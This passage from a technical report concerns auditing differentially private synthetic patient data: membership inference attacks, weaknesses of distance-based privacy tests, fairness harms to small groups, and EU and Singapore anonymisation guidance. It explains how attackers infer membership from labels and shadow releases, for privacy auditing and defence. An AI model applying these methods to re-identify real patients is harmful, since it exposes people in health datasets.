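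If the hospital draws its rows from column ranges, the feature values reveal nothing, so the attacker can use only the labels. The attacker can relabel the same published rows in every shadow release and measure how often each row is labelled "readmitted" with and without the target's record. If one row gets that label 60% of the time with the record and 50% without it, seeing "readmitted" on that row in the actual release multiplies the odds of membership by 1.2. Seeing it on ten such rows, if their labels are independent, multiplies the odds by about 6.2.

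When a noisy vote sets the labels, the auditor can test the effect of removing a patient by rerunning only that patient's teacher, because the other 49 teachers' votes stay the same. Suppose the removal changes v of that teacher's votes on 100 labelled rows. With noise of 10 votes and no agreement check, a formula used by Alrawajfeh and colleagues gives an upper limit of Φ(√v / 10) on the AUC of any attack on that patient, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The limit is 0.62 for a patient who changes 10 votes, 0.71 for 30, and 0.84 for all 100. The hospital could calculate this for each of its 1,000 patients, but would have to keep the results private.

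This calculation assumes the software runs the vote as designed, so the hospital still has to attack releases from its real software. If an attack's AUC is clearly above 0.84 for any patient, the code has a bug.

### A control that leaks

An attack that finds no leak may be too weak to detect one, so the auditor should first try it on a release that certainly leaks, known as a positive control. Nnona did this by passing off 900 real training records as synthetic. Three of the four attacks detected the leak on both datasets. The fourth looked for exact matches and did poorly on Adult, because only about 52 of the 1,500 members it was testing were among the 900 records. On the DP releases at ε = 2, the strongest attack reached an AUC of only 0.53.

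Passing off real records as synthetic tests whether an attack can find copied features. When the synthetic rows are drawn from column ranges, the control has to leak through its labels instead. The hospital could create such a control by labelling the same rows with a nearest-neighbour teacher, or with the teachers' majority vote without noise. If the attack can't find the 34-year-old with the eleven-week stay in the nearest-neighbour version, its failure on the noisy version isn't evidence that the noisy version is private.

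Nnona asked one general question about 3,000 people at once and didn't rerun the generator with and without each person, so the test could miss a few badly exposed records. Yao and colleagues did test each of 1,000 records from Adult, using BayNet, a generator with no DP guarantee. The attack's AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 records and at least 0.8 for 54. They also tried a score meant to predict which records are most vulnerable. It did better than picking records at random, but its top 100 left out many of the vulnerable ones.

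Picking the worst result out of many also exaggerates the risk, because some records will look exposed by chance. Alrawajfeh and colleagues reduce this problem by reporting the lower end of each record's 95% confidence interval. Even if nothing leaked, about 25 of their 1,014 records would still have a lower end above 0.5. The auditor can deal with this by using fresh shadow releases to retest the records that look most exposed.

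*Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends running many attacks and reporting the most successful one. Its software includes 13 attacks that need only the synthetic table and, for some, a sample from the same population. Across nine generators and 48 datasets, no attack was always the best, and better synthetic data generally leaked more.

These attacks take little compute because they don't retrain the generator. But most of them measure how densely the synthetic rows cluster around a person's record. If the rows are drawn from column ranges, these attacks may find nothing even when the labels leak, so the hospital should also run an attack on the labels.

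The result of an attack on the real table depends on private records. If the hospital adjusts its noise until the attack fails, it has tuned on those records without counting the privacy loss. It should do most of its testing on a similar public dataset, with the same code and settings, where it can repeat the tests freely. It can then attack its own table once, as a final check for leaks, and keep the result inside the hospital.

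### Why distance to the closest record is a poor test

Many companies and researchers use a quicker test, which measures how far each synthetic row is from the most similar real record. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025), a review by staff of the synthetic-data company Gretel, describes several versions. Some report the median distance, and others report the distance that 5% of rows fall below. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) proposes comparing the synthetic rows with both the training records and an equal number of held-out real records, which were not used to train the generator. The table passes if about half the synthetic rows are closer to a training record than to a held-out one.

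Steier and colleagues write that a share of 50% or less gives an attacker no hint about who was in the training data. Experiments by Yao and colleagues contradict this kind of claim. They made more than 10,000 synthetic tables using three generators and three datasets, and compared the 5% distance for synthetic rows with that for unseen real records. Every table passed in seven of the nine combinations of generator and dataset. Yet in most of the nine combinations, the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for many of the 100 unusual records they targeted, and 0.8 for some.

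Failing the test was no more informative than passing it. In one combination, 12% of the tables failed a stricter version that also checked for exact matches, but excluding them made no real difference to the attack's success. All 20 tables from two diffusion models also passed. On most of them, an attacker with only the synthetic data could identify more than 5% of the members tested without mistaking any of the 200 non-members for members.

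A synthetic table can pass the distance test and still reveal that someone was in the training data, as one record in Adult shows. Only one person in the dataset has "Holland-Netherlands" as native country. This value appeared in 92% of the synthetic tables from a generator called CTGAN when that person was in the training data, and in none when the person was not. Anyone who saw the value could therefore be sure that the person was in the training data, but every table passed the test. A distance adds up the differences over all the columns, so one revealing value hardly affects it. The rows with this value weren't the closest to the person's record.

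The test is even worse for a labelled release, because rows drawn from column ranges usually lie far from any real patient and so pass almost automatically, whatever their labels reveal. In the nearest-neighbour example, the row that exposed the 34-year-old described someone six years older whose stay was a week shorter.

The test can also raise false alarms. Nnona found that rows from a language model fine-tuned under DP were closer to the training records than unseen real records were. But the generated rows were just as close to a group of unseen records, so the model was producing typical rows rather than copies.

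As the 2021 paper on held-out records points out, deleting the synthetic rows that match a real patient would itself reveal the patient. A large enough synthetic table should contain that combination of values by chance, so its absence would show that it had been removed.

Pathak, Basak and Jana (2026), in *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators*, propose using distances to estimate the probability that a person is a member. The data holder measures the distance from each member and non-member to the nearest synthetic row, then fits a smooth curve to each group's distances. The heights of the two curves at a person's distance give this probability. The data holder can then report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which a pass-or-fail result doesn't allow.

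The method needs no shadow generators and ran about 200,000 times faster than an attack that uses them. On Texas hospital records, it told members from non-members with 97.5% accuracy for one generator and 50.5% for another. It still reduces each person to a single distance, so it would probably miss the "Holland-Netherlands" leak. It is useful as a first check, but passing it doesn't show that a release is safe.

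### TabPATE's own attack test

Wahdany and colleagues attacked TabPATE's student with LiRA and found near-random success at both ε = 1 and ε = 10. They show this result only for Credit-G, a dataset on which the student's balanced accuracy was at most 56.5%, not far above guessing. The student had learned very little from the labels, so its predictions gave the attack little information. The labels themselves might still have exposed someone, since a label can depend on one person's data without being useful for prediction. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about releases from which a student learns well.

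The result at ε = 1 adds little because, if the software is correct, the theorem already limits every attack tightly. A convincing test matters more at ε = 10, where the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

The attacker in this test sees only the student's predictions, while a real recipient also has the labelled table. The comparison model was TabPFN with the real records in its context, which shows that LiRA can detect a direct leak, but not that it could detect one that has passed through labels on synthetic rows. The paper also reports a single curve for all records, with no separate results for the most exposed people.

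Even the figures for the unprotected model are inconsistent. In the main text, LiRA has an AUC of about 0.76 on Credit-G and finds 10.9% of members at a 1% false positive rate. In an appendix, what appears to be the same attack on the same dataset has an AUC of 0.66 and finds 4.7%. The paper promises further results on larger datasets, but only for attacks on unprotected models.

A more convincing test would use Diabetes or Adult Income, where the students predicted well at ε = 10. It would give the attacker the whole labelled table, use the same votes without noise as the positive control, and report the result for each record. Testing one more person would require rerunning only one teacher, because the other votes would already be counted.

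## Harms that the privacy guarantee does not cover

If the hospital's release passes all of these checks and its stated epsilon is correct, differential privacy (DP) limits how much more anyone can learn about a patient because that patient's record was in the table. It doesn't limit what they can learn about patients in general, and it doesn't make the labels correct or equally reliable for everyone.

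### Predictions about people outside the data

The release is useful because a student trained on it can predict outcomes for people who were never in the private records. Suppose an insurer uses a student to score 1,000 customers who have just left other hospitals, 100 of whom will be readmitted within 30 days. A student with the average accuracy of TabPATE's students at ε = 10 could flag 49 of those 100, along with 180 of the other 900. The readmission rate would be 21% among the flagged customers and under 7% among the rest. The insurer might save money by dropping everyone it flagged, although nearly four in five of them would not have been readmitted in that time.

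No value of epsilon protects these customers. More noise would only make the student model less accurate for everybody, including a doctor who wanted the same prediction to arrange follow-up visits.

The argument that this is not a privacy breach is that the insurer would have reached almost the same prediction without the person's data. A customer who was never a patient contributed nothing to the release, and if a patient in the table had withdrawn, the prediction would have barely changed. In both cases the prediction comes from what many other people have in common. If that were a breach, any study linking a habit to a disease would violate the privacy of everyone with the habit, including people who were not in the study.

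The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, uses the same reasoning in its draft test for anonymous data, set out in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under this test, an inference about a person counts against a dataset only if it depends on that person's own record. An assessor can check this by producing the dataset with and without the record and seeing whether the inference works equally well. The definition of DP uses the same comparison between neighbouring tables. In one example, a bank learns from anonymised loan histories which kinds of borrower tend to default, then rates a new applicant as high-risk. The histories can still be anonymous, because the applicant was never in them.

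The reply is that the customer loses their insurance either way. They also have less control than in an ordinary breach, since withdrawing their record wouldn't help, and a customer who isn't in the table has no record to withdraw. The first argument still stands, but a small epsilon is not enough to decide whether the hospital should release the table at all.

EU law puts some of the responsibility on the insurer. The EDPB treats an inferred fact about a named person as personal data, even when the inference comes from anonymous data, so the insurer needs a legal basis for scoring its customers. If the hospital publishes the table worldwide, it can't rely on every user being bound by this rule.

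A release can also harm whole groups. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) warns that synthetic data does not protect sensitive trends, because it will reproduce them. If patients from one neighbourhood often return after drug overdoses, an accurate release could stigmatise everyone who lives there. The PDPC also tells organisations, in its *Guide on Synthetic Data Generation* (2024, revised July 2026), to consider how much of a population their data cover. If the source table holds 90% of the people who attend a counselling service, an outsider who knows only this is already 90% sure that a given client is in it. A release at ε = 1 could raise that to at most 96%. With 20% coverage, the limit would be 40%.

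### Why small groups get worse labels

Dividing the records among many teachers disadvantages small groups. Suppose 50 of the hospital's 1,000 patients live far away and often go home too early, so a short stay means high risk for them but low risk for most other patients. If each teacher trains on 20 records, those records include one such patient on average, and more than a third of the teachers have none.

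Suppose 35 of the 50 teachers apply the general rule to a distant patient with a short stay, and 15 have learned the exception. With noise of 10 votes, the published label is wrong 92% of the time. A larger epsilon doesn't help, because without noise the label would always be wrong. A single model trained on all the records would at least have had 50 examples to learn from.

The agreement check drops more rows when the teachers are more evenly split. In the earlier example, 30% of rows with a 27 to 23 vote passed, compared with 66% of rows with a 41 to 9 vote. If the distant patients made up 5% of the candidate rows and their rows had the close votes, they would supply only about 2 of every 100 published labels.

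Drawing rows from column ranges can offset this. If the hospital draws both values of a yes-or-no "lives far away" column equally often, half the candidate rows and about 31% of the published labels are for distant patients. But 39% of the distant patients' labels would go against the teachers' narrow majority.

The problem can easily go unnoticed in the usual scores. Balanced accuracy averages over outcomes rather than groups of people. Ordinary accuracy falls by only 5 percentage points if the student model is wrong about all 50 distant patients.

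Other DP methods have similar weaknesses. AIM and MST add the same amount of noise to large and small counts. Noise of 11 patients changes a count of 170 by about 6% but a count of 17 by about 65%. DP-SGD limits how much each record can change the model, and the records that would change it most tend to be those it fits badly.

### Measured gaps between groups

*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) cites Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), who found that DP-SGD reduced accuracy most for minority groups, and notes that PATE can also widen gaps between groups. Results for DP synthetic tables are mixed. In one comparison, most generators made predictions less fair, but another study found that methods based on marginals often preserved or improved fairness.

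Angelozzi and Arcolezi test AIM on four datasets, at twelve values of epsilon from 0.05 to 20, repeating each test 20 times. They compare men with women in two income datasets, and Black with white defendants in COMPAS, which covers 5,050 criminal defendants. The fourth dataset is simulated. They conclude that DP alone generally makes predictions less accurate and can widen the gaps between groups.

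They then tested whether standard fairness methods still work on DP tabular data. The next table compares students trained with and without a fairness method on the same kind of DP data, over about 21,000 pairs of results.

| Gap between the two groups | Average change in the gap | Pairs in which the gap shrank |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all predictions that are correct | +0.02 | 40.0% |
| Share of actual positives that the student finds | −0.12 | 72.6% |
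| Share of people predicted positive | −0.09 | 74.4% |

If a student model identified 80% of the men who would be readmitted but only 50% of the women, an average improvement would narrow that gap from 30 percentage points to 18. The gap in overall accuracy between men and women would grow slightly, so a recipient has to decide which gap matters more.

These figures measure how much of a gap the fairness methods removed, not how much of it DP caused. The benchmark generated its tables with the SmartNoise library. Nnona found faults in that library's AIM and MST code, which may have contributed to the poor results on DP tables.

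The most reliable methods adjusted the finished student's predictions and left the training data unchanged. One changes predictions near the cut-off in favour of the disadvantaged group. Another changes some predictions at random, with probabilities chosen to equalise the two groups' error rates. The better of these two gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness in 73% of comparisons with methods that change the data, and in 79% of comparisons with methods that change the training.

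Such adjustments need a set of people with known outcomes. In the main benchmark these were real records outside the DP guarantee, but the conclusions held when Angelozzi and Arcolezi used DP synthetic records instead. A labelled release is less suitable because its outcomes are the teachers' predictions. Equalising error rates on those labels would make the student agree with the teachers equally often for both groups, even if the teachers were wrong about one of them. The recipient therefore needs some of their own records of real patients with known outcomes.

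### Predictions that look like records

A synthetic row's label, such as "readmitted: no", is a prediction, though it looks like a real patient's outcome. It carries over any errors in the hospital's records, even if every step satisfies DP exactly. Suppose patients who live far away usually go to a hospital nearer home when they fall ill again, so the first hospital records them as not readmitted. Teacher models trained on those records will predict that such patients are low-risk, and the released labels will contain the same error. A student model trained on the release may then recommend against follow-up visits for the people who need them most.

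Hard labels can also distort accurately recorded differences between groups. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another are readmitted, and nothing else in the table separates the patients. Well-informed teachers would vote "not readmitted" for everyone, so a threefold difference in risk would disappear. If the rates were 55% and 45%, they would label everyone in the first group "readmitted" and nobody in the second. AIM can preserve such differences because it draws outcomes at approximately the measured rates.

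Voting can't correct an error that the teachers share. In TabPATE the teachers are all the same pretrained model, so any bias from its pretraining can appear in every teacher's vote.

Few studies have checked how often findings from DP synthetic data hold on the real records. In *Training-Free Private Synthesis with Validation*, Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026) report one such check, a case study in which four researchers looked for patterns in synthetic school data. Programs written by language models had generated the data from DP statistics. On average, only 36% of the researchers' findings held on the real data. This was a small study of complex data about pupils, so the figure is weak evidence about a simple patient table, but it is a good reason to treat findings from a release as provisional.

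Ito and colleagues let researchers send their analysis code to the data holder, who runs it on the real records and returns summary results. These results have no DP noise, so the process as a whole loses its DP guarantee. In their tests, this step leaked a measurable but moderate amount of information.

The hospital could instead reserve some privacy budget for checking a student. At ε = 0.1, it could count the student's correct predictions for its 1,000 patients, adding Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 14 patients, or 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. For the 50 distant patients, the same noise is about 28 points, which makes the result useless. Reducing it to 2.8 points would take ε = 1. Small groups are therefore the most likely to get bad labels, and checking those labels uses the most privacy budget.

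### What to tell the recipient

The PDPC recommends a data dictionary that lists each column's meaning, format and permitted values. It also asks whether a column can be derived from others, and if so how. In a labelled release the outcome column should have such an entry, because the labelling model derived it from the features. Besides the privacy figures, the documentation should include:

- a warning that the outcomes are predictions, and that nobody should calculate readmission rates from them;
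- the way the hospital recorded real readmissions, and which cases it is likely to have missed;
- the source of the synthetic rows, so that the recipient doesn't mistake their ages or lengths of stay for those of real patients;
- the rows that failed the agreement check, with the outcome left blank;
- any accuracy figures for real patients, overall and by group, with the noise and privacy cost of each.

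The hospital can publish the refused rows without further privacy loss if it has used worst-case accounting, because the privacy budget already covers every check. Publishing them lets the recipient see which kinds of patient the release leaves out.

The PDPC also advises organisations to label synthetic data clearly so that staff don't confuse it with the source data. A column marking every row as synthetic would be safer than a separate note, since documentation often gets separated from the file.

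### Whether the release is personal data in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies to making personal data anonymous, though not to the anonymous data that result. The hospital processes health records to produce the release, so it needs a legal basis and one of the exemptions that permit the use of health data.

The EDPB proposes three criteria for the finished table:

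1. It contains no unique combination of values that relates to one person.
2. Nobody can link its records to other data about the same person.
3. Nobody can draw a conclusion about a person that depends on that person's own record and could affect their rights or interests.

A dataset that meets all three is anonymous. One that fails needs further analysis and may still turn out to be anonymous.

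Rows drawn from public column ranges should meet the first two criteria, because they describe nobody, even if one resembles a patient. A generator trained without DP could fail both by copying a record. The third criterion concerns the labels, and the EDPB mentions synthetic data as a possible source of such conclusions. A DP guarantee is direct evidence on this criterion. At ε = 1, the labels could still noticeably raise an outsider's suspicion, as in the counselling example, but only up to a known limit. At ε = 10, the theorem guarantees very little, and the hospital would have to rely on attack tests.

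The EDPB requires the chance of identification to be insignificant for every person in the data, so average attack results would not be enough. An attack counts as successful even if it works on only one person, provided the attacker can tell which result is right. If a method correctly infers one employee's salary but the attacker cannot tell whose, the data can still pass.

There is therefore a reasonable case that a release at around ε = 1, with rows drawn from column ranges, is anonymous, although a regulator might not consider the remaining risk insignificant. At ε = 10, the case depends on how convincing the tests are. This is an interpretation of a draft, which does not give any value of ε legal force.

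The guidelines were open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Once final, they will replace an opinion from 2014. They follow a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). A hospital that publishes its table for anyone to download has to consider everyone who might use it, including people who know its patients.

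The GDPR may change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and the member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data. The member states still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing definition continued to apply.

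### What Singapore asks for

The PDPC's guide has five steps. An organisation first decides what the synthetic data are for and how much risk it will accept. It then prepares the source data, generates the synthetic data and checks their quality, tests them with simulated attacks, and manages the remaining risk through measures such as access controls, contracts and regular reviews. The PDPC generally does not consider fully synthetic data to be personal data if they have gone through good safeguards and show a low risk.

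DP is optional in this process. The PDPC mentions it as one way to add noise and notes that it has no universal implementation standard. The PDPC also sets no risk limit. Some organisations use the limit of 0.09 that the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada apply to publishing clinical data, but that figure doesn't convert to an epsilon, and the PDPC cautions that the calculation for synthetic data is very different.

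The two authorities also treat recipients differently. The PDPC tells organisations to assess a recipient's ability and motivation to identify people, and to use contracts to forbid recipients from trying. The EDPB warns against relying on a lack of motivation, because it is hard to prove and can change. It accepts contracts only as a supplement to technical protection. A hospital sharing the same table in both jurisdictions should therefore plan for the EDPB's stricter view.

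The PDPC suggests removing outliers when the purpose doesn't require them and the risk of identification is high, but this needs care in a DP release. It would protect the 34-year-old with the eleven-week stay, but it could remove much of a small group whose labels are already the least reliable. If the hospital picks the outliers by comparing patients with one another, adding one record can change which other records the hospital removes, and the privacy proof no longer holds. A limit fixed in advance from public knowledge, such as excluding all stays over 60 days, avoids that problem. The documentation should then warn recipients not to use the student for patients with longer stays.
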